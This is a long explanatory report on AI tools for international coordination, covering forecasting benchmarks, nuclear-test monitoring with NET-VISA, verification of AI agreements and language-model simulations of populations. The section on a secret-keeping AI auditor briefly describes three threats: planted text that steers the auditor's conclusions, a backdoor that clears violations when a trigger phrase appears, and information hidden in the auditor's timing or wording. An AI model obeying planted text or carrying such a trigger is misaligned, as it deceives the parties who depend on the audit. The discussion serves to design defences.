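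Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup open to anybody. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict new data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants scored points for being accurate, and for being accurate early. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

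The cup is weaker evidence than the Pro rounds about the best human forecasters, because many of them don't enter, and it covers only four months. But luck could explain one win more easily than three of the top five places. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. Before the cup ended, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they now nearly could, though by then he was working with one of the AI forecasting companies.

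### Three objections to the parity claim

The sharpest criticism of the July report came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts come from a single point in time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. They worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, both of which improve accuracy. The statistical link between their questions and those that today's systems answer also gets weaker every month.

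This is a fair complaint about ForecastBench, but the Metaculus rounds largely resolve it. In July 2026 Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that Pros led the bots by a large margin. The spring results, published in September, no longer showed a large lead.

The second objection, from Good Judgment, is that many of the questions, including some in the supposedly harder market half, can be answered largely by looking things up. Its examples are whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. AI has an obvious advantage on such questions, though doing well on them gives little reassurance to a government that wants to know whether a rival will ratify a treaty. The cup's question on data centres was closer to that kind of judgement, but neither contest had enough questions on diplomacy to show how well AI forecasts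 it.

The third is the most serious for coordination. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, entrants see the market price of each market question, and they can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculated what copying would earn, using the benchmark's 0–100 index, on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

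| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own models, no price shown | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus could test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

Superforecasters don't meet that standard either, and they saw the prices too. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both were already the subject of the dispute, so there is a case for testing them without the correction, and both then beat the price. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100, which left little room for improvement. So the objection shows that AI and people both add only a little to what traders already know on these questions, not that people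 are still ahead.

A treaty negotiator usually has no market price to start from. Few traders would bet on whether a particular inspection clause will survive ten years, and those who did might know very little. Without prices, the systems in both ForecastBench and the study by Afifi and colleagues forecast poorly, but they were weak systems. ForecastBench's own models had no access to news, and the other study's models worked through strict filters. As Good Judgment complains, how well the best systems forecast without a price is still unexplored. That question matters more to diplomacy than whether they match superforecasters.

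### If we sign, what happens?

Most of the questions in these tests ask whether something will happen. But a government deciding whether to sign an agreement wants to know what will happen if it signs and if it doesn't. The first step towards an answer is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another occurs. AI companies already sell these forecasts. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This November 2026 article draws on conversations with the Institute's staff, who expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. They were preparing a better test.

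Conditional questions also yield less training data. If states have a 10% chance of signing a treaty, a question that begins "if they sign" has a 90% chance of never being scored.

A conditional forecast can mislead even when it is perfectly accurate. Suppose two states are on good terms half the time and bad terms the other half. They sign a treaty 80% of the time when on good terms and 20% when on bad terms. The chance of a military clash in the next five years is 10% on good terms and 40% on bad terms, and the treaty makes no difference to it. Clashes will then follow 16% of the occasions when the states sign and 34% of those when they don't. A forecaster who reports these two figures is right, but a minister who reads them would think that signing roughly halves the risk. The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much the signature itself changes the outcome.

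One way to get closer is to split the question. In the example, a forecaster would see 10% with or without a treaty if relations are good, and 40% with or without one if they are bad, and would conclude that the treaty does nothing. Astral Codex Ten notes that ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, an absurd number to ask people to forecast but a manageable one for AI. At least one company does something similar, although there are no studies of how well it works. The approach can only correct for factors that somebody thought to include, and governments sign or refuse treaties for reasons they keep to themselves.

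Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Institute therefore practises on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect, which they then ask AI systems to forecast. Few people would expect skill at predicting Freeciv to carry over to predicting governments, but the Institute hopes that accuracy will drop by a similar amount in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. That is a guess until somebody finds a way to check it.

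Two more weaknesses matter for agreements about AI in particular. The first is that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts regard these misses as one correlated error that could reverse, and others think the usual method of starting from historical frequencies fails in this field. The second is that treaties last for decades, and researchers can't wait that long to find out whether a forecaster is any good.

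A forecast can also change the event it predicts. In the test-ban example, once monitoring is good enough, each state does best to do whatever it expects the other to do. If both believe the same forecaster, announcing that compliance is certain makes both comply, and announcing that it is impossible makes both test. Either forecast would earn a perfect Brier score of 0, although one of them leaves both states much better off. The score works well for elections, but here it gives the forecaster no basis for choosing between the two announcements. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the field's open problems.

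### A forecaster that rivals would trust

A shared forecast helps rivals only if both believe it, and each may distrust whoever built the system. A public track record is the obvious way to address this. If a forecaster has answered thousands of live questions on a site that neither side controls, both can check its score without trusting its maker.

A rival intelligence service would immediately see that a forecaster can have a good average score and still lie on a few chosen questions. Shifting a forecast by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score. If a developer shifted only the ten forecasts about a particular negotiation, out of 10,000, the average would rise by 0.00004, which no test would detect.

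Reading the system's reasoning might help, since language models can explain their forecasts. But Xu and colleagues caution that a coherent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, which is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. A stronger safeguard would be for both sides to train a forecaster together from an open model, on agreed questions, and freeze it before negotiations start. Afifi and colleagues released their training environment, questions and records, so materials for this already exist. Alternatively, each state could run its own system and compare results. Agreement between forecasters built by adversaries would be more convincing than either forecast alone, and any disagreement would at least help negotiators identify what they need to discuss.

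Neither arrangement overcomes secrecy. Each government will withhold some facts about its own intentions from a shared system, and those facts may decide whether it complies. Commercial incentives also discourage sharing. The Straits Times article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and that some in the industry fear countries such as Russia or China could build better systems. People who think this way see forecasting as an advantage to keep from rivals.

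### Forecasting and the four tests

Forecasting has plenty of data for the kinds of questions traders like. Politics made up 40% of the training questions that Afifi and colleagues used, and crypto and finance another 34%, all with forecast dates between 7 and 90 days before the answer. Long-range questions about compliance with agreements are scarce, and synthetic questions can't make up the shortage unless their outcomes are already known.

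AI forecasting has the best objective of any case so far. The Brier score is easy to compute, people with opposite politics can accept it, and it rewards the truth. But it is not enough when the forecast itself affects what people do, as a coordination tool's forecasts are meant to.

Testing is AI forecasting's strongest point. ForecastBench and Metaculus do for forecasting roughly what CASP did for proteins, with regular rounds of questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and they recorded a large improvement in AI forecasts over two years. To be useful to negotiators, they would need rounds that include conditional questions and leave out market prices, which an organiser could arrange fairly cheaply. A funder wanting to speed up forecasting for coordination would probably get more from paying for those rounds than for another bot, especially since Astral Codex Ten puts general models only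 about six months behind the specialised systems.

Hedge funds, companies and at least one government already use AI forecasting; the start-up Mantic has worked for the British state. Price is not an obstacle, since FutureSearch, a competitor of Mantic's, charges a few dollars for a forecast and takes ten minutes, while one from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. But politicians have been slow to take any forecasts seriously, and advising one government privately is different from providing forecasts that two hostile governments consult together.

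## Treaty verification: detecting nuclear tests and the harder case of AI agreements

A government can use a forecast to judge what a rival will probably do, but a treaty partner also wants to know what the rival has done. A real monitoring network like the one in the earlier test-ban example has collected data for about 30 years, and a statistical model called NET-VISA finds many events that the network's older software missed. NET-VISA could learn from thousands of earthquakes, but a detector for violations of an agreement to limit AI development would have no comparable record.

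### The monitoring network and its analysts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and 187 states have signed it, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them have not, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring system provisionally.

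The complete system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations at the end of 2025. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

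Software in Vienna first examines the vibrations recorded at each station separately and marks every moment when the signal rises sharply above its recent average. Seismologists call such a moment an arrival. The software then works out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event, and where and when that event happened.

The second step is difficult because as many as 90% of arrivals are false, nobody knows the waves' exact speeds, and thousands of arrivals a day can combine in a vast number of ways. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reported that the software then in use, Global Association, missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious.

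Human analysts therefore review the automatic list, deleting spurious events, correcting locations and adding events the software missed. The events they confirm make up the Late Event Bulletin, which Arora and colleagues treated as the truth when they trained and tested their model. A stricter list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, keeps only events that meet certain rules, such as detection by at least three of the network's primary seismic stations. According to a conference abstract from the CTBTO, the share of confirmed events that fail these rules rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as more stations contributed to the bulletins.

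### From signals to events

NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains all the arrivals, including the false ones. It uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(events | signals) ∝ *P*(events) × *P*(signals | events)

The first factor on the right is how plausible the events are before considering the signals. Arora and colleagues estimated from past bulletins that the network records about 4.6 events an hour, mostly where earthquakes have happened before. They also used a standard seismological law that events become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude.

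The second factor is how likely the stations were to record these signals if the events happened. For each station, the model estimates the chance of detecting an event of a given size, depth and distance, and how far the arrival time is likely to differ from the prediction. It also estimates how often the station reports noise. Estimates for stations with little data lean towards the average of all the others.

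Suppose two arrivals might have come from an earthquake under the Pacific, and the odds of an earthquake at that place and time were 1 to 1,000 beforehand. If each arrival is 200 times as likely to come from the earthquake as from noise, the odds become 40 to 1 in favour. But a third station nearby, which would have detected such an earthquake 95% of the time, recorded nothing. A missed detection is 20 times less likely if the earthquake happened, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. Global Association ignored stations that detected nothing, and Arora and colleagues count the use of this evidence among the advantages of their approach.

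No computer can compare every possible set of events, so NET-VISA searches step by step. It proposes events that could explain single arrivals, then repeatedly reassigns arrivals and adjusts each event's place, time, depth and size. It deletes any event whose arrivals are better explained as noise.

A model that expects earthquakes in the usual places could overlook an explosion where earthquakes are rare, so Arora and colleagues spread 0.1% of the location probability evenly over the whole Earth. An explosion far from any known earthquake still starts out about a thousand times less probable than one at an average location, but a clear signal can outweigh that. In one case they describe in detail, the evidence from each of two stations favoured a real event over noise by more than 100,000 to one.

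### The fall in missed events

Arora and colleagues trained the model on two and a half months of data from 2009, containing 8,313 confirmed events, and tested it on a separate week. They counted an event as found if the software placed it within 5 degrees (about 550 kilometres) and 50 seconds of the analysts' location and time. The CTBTO's data centre also ran its own evaluation with the stricter bulletin and looser matching rules.

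| Test | Events in the bulletin | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Three months, 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| 27.5 hours after Japan's 2011 earthquake | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% |

In the first test, missed events fell from about 252 to 96, the reduction of around 60% that the researchers report. The data centre's three-month test was larger and more independent, and its figures imply a reduction of 45%. This rises to 55% after excluding the 340 events that neither system could have matched because the first processing step had picked up too few arrivals. About half of the events on both automatic lists had no match in the stricter bulletin, although some of these were probably real events that failed its rules.

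NET-VISA's advantage was greatest when evidence was limited. Both systems found every event that stations on all sides had recorded. When all the stations that recorded an event lay within the same quarter of the compass, the older Global Association software found 49% of events and NET-VISA found 77%. Part of the gain came from NET-VISA being allowed to use arrivals from the network's auxiliary stations to propose events, which Global Association could not do.

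The analysts' bulletin is incomplete. Arora and colleagues compared it with a bulletin for the continental United States that draws on many more stations. Of 132 events there, the analysts had found 3% and NET-VISA found 14%, and about nine tenths of NET-VISA's reports in the region were real. So when a model detects a real event that the analysts who produced its training data missed, the detection can be counted as a false alarm. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* found NET-VISA generally better on a sparse global network, though it missed some events that Global Association detected.

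### Sixteen years to adoption

Analysts have used NET-VISA since 2018 to look for extra events after they finish reviewing the older software's list. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved making NET-VISA's list the starting point for that review, a change the CTBTO calls a major advance in automated detection. The approval came 16 years after the project began in 2009, even though the CTBTO had partly funded the research, employed the people who would use the software and could compare the two systems every day.

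Stuart Russell, one of NET-VISA's designers, also worked on a successor called SIGVISA. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) explains that SIGVISA uses the full recording from each station instead of a list of arrivals. Events close to one another leave similar traces, and five events at North Korea's test site produced strongly matching recordings at one station. This similarity would help more with detecting another test at a known site than with detecting the first test at a new one.

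### When violations are rare

The figures above measure how well NET-VISA finds events of any kind, nearly all of which are earthquakes. Deciding whether an event was a nuclear explosion is a separate task with very few examples. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, counted around 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since.

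Rarity makes alarms unreliable even when the detector is good. Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is a violation, and that a detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million cases it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

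Nuclear tests are rarer still. At 4.6 events an hour, the network would have recorded about a million events in the past 25 years. There were six declared nuclear tests in that time, about one for every 170,000 events. The same detector would have raised about 10,000 false alarms.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If inspectors passed all 10,098 alarms to another such detector with the same error rates, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. A third would leave about 97 real alarms and 1 false alarm. Running the same detector again would not help, because it would make the same mistakes.

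The test-ban system can combine several kinds of evidence. Earthquakes send out energy unevenly, so the pattern across seismic stations can help distinguish them from explosions, and radioactive gas can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. But a well-sealed underground test may release little gas, and the amount of radioactive xenon already in the air varies widely. The treaty also allows on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force.

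A CTBTO statement published by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre, says that the network detected all six of this century's declared tests and "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere". The record is good, but it doesn't prove that the network would detect any test, because a state that announces its test has no reason to hide it, and a small explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker signal.

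### What an AI agreement would have to check

States that agreed to limit AI development might cap the computing power used to train a model, ban models with certain abilities, or restrict the use of AI to design better AI. Inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are, what they are used for, and what the resulting models can do. They would also need some assurance that no undeclared sites exist.

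Computing power is the easiest of these to express as a number. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and one chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would need 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chips working for 100 days. That many chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But a cheating state could divide the run among 25 sites with fewer than 500 chips each, and each site might pass for an ordinary business data centre. This would slow the run, because the chips would have to exchange results between sites.

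A cap on training operations would also go out of date. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a third of the operations, a state could stay under the cap and still build what it was meant to prevent. A developer could also stop the initial training run at the cap and improve the model later. A limit on a model's abilities would avoid some of these problems, but developers might hide what the model can do or train it further after the inspectors had left.

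No treaty limits AI development yet, so there are no recorded violations for a detector to learn from. NET-VISA could learn from earthquakes instead, because they shake the ground through the same physics as explosions. A detector for AI agreements could learn what normal activity looks like from ordinary work in data centres, then flag anything unusual. But new products and failed experiments are unusual too, and violations would be rare, so most alarms would be false.

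### How a cheating party adapts

Engineers could produce example violations to train a detector by running forbidden training jobs at a test site and recording the electricity use, network traffic and chip activity. The detector would learn to recognise the methods of cheating that the engineers had thought of, but a state with a large budget could look for others.

Suppose 95% of the simulated violations use an obvious method, which the detector catches 99% of the time, and 5% use a disguise, which it catches 20% of the time. The average detection rate is 95%. But a real violator would choose the disguise and face only a 20% chance of being caught, which is below the one third needed to deter cheating in the earlier test-ban example. A government that relied on the average would wrongly believe its partner was deterred.

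People who want to cheat can adapt to a detector, unlike earthquakes. In The AI Economist, simulated workers could learn to avoid tax only because they could repeatedly observe how it worked. Parties to a treaty would also want to see how a detector worked, since neither would trust one it couldn't examine. But a state with a copy could try out disguises until one worked.

Random checks avoid part of this problem. Suppose a developer keeps records of a training run in 10,000 segments, and an inspector chooses some at random, repeats the calculations and compares the results. If the developer has falsified 1% of the segments, 41 checks have a 34% chance of finding at least one, just above the one-third threshold. A hundred checks have a 63% chance and 300 have a 95% chance. Even a developer that knows the whole procedure cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose. The checks also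 don't require examples of past violations, because the inspector compares the developer's records with the repeated calculations.

However, random checks apply only to declared work. Inspectors would have no segments to sample from a secret site, so they would still need to account for the chips. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different hardware, so the parties would have to agree how large a difference to accept.

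The weekly signatures that Vitalik Buterin proposed for AI chips would rely even less on detection. The chips would stop working without them, so nobody would have to prove a violation before acting. The scheme would not cover chips made without the mechanism, and a state might learn to remove it.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

A developer might accept checks on its electricity use but refuse to show a rival its code, its training data or its plans. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which covers a wider set of coordination tools, includes an AI auditor for this situation. It would work in these steps:

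1. The inspected party, A, and the checking party, B, agree on an auditor and on the questions it will answer.
2. The auditor reviews all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing.
3. It writes a report with its conclusions and how confident it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to mislead it.
4. Both parties receive the report, and the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

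The main attraction of using a program as an inspector is that states might give it much deeper access than they would give foreign inspectors. The program can run on a sealed machine that its operators then wipe, whereas a human inspector remembers what they have seen and may later work for a rival laboratory.

A would have to be sure that nothing except the report leaves the machine. Someone could hide information in the timing of the auditor's actions or in its choice of words. Even yes-or-no answers reveal some information. Twenty of them can single out one item among about a million, so B could extract a secret if it could choose each question after seeing the last answer. The parties could prevent this by fixing a short list of questions in advance.

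B would worry that A had shown the auditor false records. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are real or counterfeit, and measuring how often they succeed. B could also compare the records with facts it can observe, such as chip deliveries and electricity use. A would then have to make thousands of forged documents agree with one another and with the outside world. A might instead plant text in its files to steer the auditor's conclusions, since language models are known to be vulnerable to such manipulation.

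Both parties would also have to trust the auditor's code and training. A model could pass every trial and still clear a violation if its maker had secretly trained it to do so whenever a certain phrase appears. Building the auditor together, as with the shared forecaster, would make tampering harder. Forethought wants more ambitious versions to let the parties confirm that the hardware is running the agreed program and can't retain or leak data. As a first step, it proposes research on how to show exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties.

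The hardest case is an honest auditor that reports a violation. B would have no evidence to show its allies, only the verdict, and A could call the auditor faulty. Under the test ban, the CTBTO sends raw data to any signatory that wants it, so a state can analyse a suspicious event in its own data centre and judge for itself. A secret inspection doesn't allow this. The two sides could agree in advance that a reported violation opens the relevant files to a few human inspectors whom both accept. A would have to take this risk to its secrets before knowing whether the auditor makes mistakes, and B would need some way to penalise A for refusing.

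Forethought considers the technology difficult because the most useful versions may need to be very reliable. It tentatively suggests early uses in legal audits, financial audits and supply chain checks, where an error does less harm than a false accusation between nuclear powers.

### Test-ban monitoring and the four tests

Test-ban monitoring has abundant data on seismic events and very little on clandestine explosions. The seismic data was enough for NET-VISA because its task was to find events, and explosions resemble other seismic events in most of the ways that affect detection.

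The objective, agreement with the analysts' bulletin, was also easy to compute. It is close to what the treaty's members want, although the bulletin leaves out real events that the analysts missed. Someone still has to decide how many spurious events to accept for each additional real one, since a lower threshold gives the analysts more to review, but members can settle this by setting a budget.

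The system was tested more independently than the AI Economist or the learned auctions. The data centre ran its own evaluation, the regional bulletins came from other organisations, and the system then ran on live data for years alongside the software it was meant to replace. None of this measures how well it detects a test that a state has tried to hide, and a fair trial would require explosions designed to evade detection.

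The CTBTO's analysts were waiting for better software, and states that already receive its bulletins can use the results. Political users are harder to satisfy. Arora and colleagues note that the difficulty of seismic monitoring was a principal reason the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and they hoped that better detection would improve the treaty's chances. The treaty has still not entered into force.

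### AI agreements and the four tests

There would be too few real examples to train a detector for breaches of an AI agreement, and collecting more records of normal activity wouldn't fix that. Simulated cheating is a partial substitute for real cases. Random checks and controls on chips need far less data, so they are better places to start than a trained detector.

The objective would depend on the treaty's wording. A computer can check a limit of "fewer than 10²⁶ operations", but that limit matches what the parties want only until training methods improve. "No model that could help to build a dangerous weapon" is closer to their purpose but much harder to calculate. The parties would need a way to revise the wording, and they could disagree over each revision.

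An independent organiser could test detection methods before any treaty exists. It could give one set of teams a data centre in which to hide forbidden training runs, and ask another set to find them without seeing the developers' secrets. Regular rounds would show whether detection was improving faster than disguise, much as CASP's rounds showed progress in predicting protein structures. The hiding teams would need skill, money and a reward for winning, or the results would make detection look more effective than it is.

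The users would be governments that want an agreement but don't trust each other, and none of them can use such a system alone. Companies that need confidential audits have simpler reasons to buy one, and their use would build a record of the system's errors. A rival government would still want to know how the system performs against an opponent with the resources of a state.

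## Simulating policy with language-model populations

Governments want to know how people will respond to an untried treaty or tax before they adopt it. The AI Economist could not predict this, because its simulated workers responded only to coins and effort. Several groups have since replaced such agents with language models, which are trained on a vast amount of text by and about people and can answer as a person described in the prompt. These groups hope that a thousand simulated people will react to a new rule roughly as a thousand real people would.

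### From one profile to a population

Researchers make a language model stand in for a person by giving it a profile, a situation and a question. In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), for example, one prompt describes Adam Mills, a 58-year-old newspaper delivery worker in San Antonio with about $13,000 in savings. It also gives his expected income, last month's spending, current prices and the tax rates. The model replies with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how willing he is to work this month and one for the share of his money he will spend.

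To simulate a population, researchers write many profiles whose ages, jobs and incomes match census figures, have a language model answer the same question as each person, and add up the answers. To test a policy, they run the simulation once with the policy and once without it, and the difference is the predicted effect. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents, of vaccine hesitancy, and of countries' positions on international events.

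A simulated population can give realistic answers and still get the effect of a policy wrong. Suppose 60% of real people support a carbon tax, and a leaflet raises that to 62%. A simulated population that goes from 60% to 70% would match an opinion poll taken before the leaflet, but overstate the leaflet's effect fivefold. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this argument against much of the early validation work.

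### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison of simulated and real individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent their answers and choices were.

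The researchers gave the model each person's interview, their other survey answers, or both, and asked it to predict answers it hadn't seen.

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the person's real answer |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
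| A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, with both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Profiles made only of demographic facts, which many policy simulations use, did hardly better than giving everybody the most common answer. Interviews helped a lot, and interviews combined with survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers.

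Other papers often quote an 85% figure from the first version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own answers, not the share of simulated answers that matched the real ones. Dividing the newer results the same way gives about 87% for the interviews, but also about 75% for giving everyone the most common answer.

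Memorised results could explain little of the gain from interviews. The model may have known how Americans usually answer this survey, since the results are public, but the most common answers in the 2022 edition match only 56.3% of participants' answers to the 132 questions that the study and that edition share. The model can't have memorised the private answers of people recruited for the study. The interviews could also leak answers, because participants sometimes mention the answer to a survey question in passing. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten.

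The improvement did not extend to games played for money, which included a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The public goods game resembles the investment game that DeepMind used to design redistribution rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of people's choices were off by an average of 0.27 when based on demographic facts and 0.29 when based on interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players maximised their own earnings more often than people did. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to simulate coordination problems, because these games are coordination problems.

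The simulated people also overreacted to experiments. Populations built from demographic facts exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 8.2, and those built from interviews and surveys by 4.9. The model still ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes. Correlation ignores this kind of exaggeration, so if real effects of 1, 2 and 3 points are predicted as 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is still 1. Five experiments is also a very small sample, and all had already been published, so the model's training data may have included them.

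Comparing simulations with ordinary statistics is another useful check. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of a country's answers that would have to change for the prediction to be exactly right. On questions held out from familiar surveys, its simulated population was off by 4.5%, a standard model using demographic data by 5.1%, and the plain national average by 5.6%. The simulation did best, but the simpler methods were nearly as accurate.

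### Centaur and the psychology experiments

Developers can train a model on how people behave instead of describing each person in more detail. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The fine-tuned model predicts a participant's next choice from a written description of the task and the choices so far.

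*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Centaur predicts people's decisions remarkably well but disputes that this makes it a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that no human produced. Neither objection would matter much to a finance ministry if the predictions held up under new rules. It is harder to tell how far they would, because the people in a held-out test had often done the same experiments as the people in the training data. A model can do well on such a test by learning how participants in that experiment usually behave. Llama's original training data probably also included papers about many of the classic experiments.

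Binz and colleagues claim more broadly that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim has already drawn pointed criticism of the methods. If true, it would settle most of the questions in this field, since nearly any tax law can be expressed in language. But choosing between two buttons in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to take a second job.

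### Predicting the results of experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments. The experiments used representative samples of Americans and covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read one version of a message, others read another, and everyone answers the same question. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to each version and took the difference as the predicted effect.

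An earlier version of the study, *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy remained high on studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so memorisation can't explain the whole result. As with Park's five experiments, though, a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effect sizes are right.

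Memorisation is a bigger worry when models predict the results of published experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, some of which the models may have read. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions are common in policy. For instance, a childcare subsidy may raise employment only where there are enough nurseries.

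In the cleanest test so far, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked directly for the size of each effect, without simulating a population. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, which assign people by chance to receive a programme or not. A trial's control group shows, on average, what would have happened without the programme, so Vivalt could score the models' causal forecasts.

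OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers released after its knowledge cut-off. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely an outcome varies between people. On an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be about 0.8 points. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Many of the effects were small, so even always predicting no effect did fairly well.

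Vivalt took unusual care to check that the models were not forecasting from memory. They had no internet access and had to report any result they recalled. They reported none in the papers she kept, though they did recognise results in some papers she had excluded because of earlier publicity. Even after she removed the ten papers that a model had forecast best, its forecasts still beat the average of the other forecasts. Perhaps the best evidence against recall is that Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly as well as Astra on the same questions, with a mean squared error of 0.023, although its training data ended in August 2025, nine months before the results came out.

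Even if a single question to a language model gives a good forecast, simulating a thousand people with the same model can show who gains and who loses. The simulated people can also interact, as when one household's spending becomes another's income. Testing both methods on the same trials could show whether simulation improves the forecasts.

### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the two-level design of the AI Economist with language models at both levels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, plays all 100 workers, who are the taxpayers. Each worker has a fixed skill, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Income is skill multiplied by hours. The government divides all tax revenue equally among the workers.

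Each worker also has a profile that a language model wrote from facts about the US population. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur for whom "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success". Another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. In the main version of the simulation, the model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax policy, and a dissatisfied worker loses utility. The simulation is meant to discover how different people respond to taxes, but the profiles already specify part of that response.

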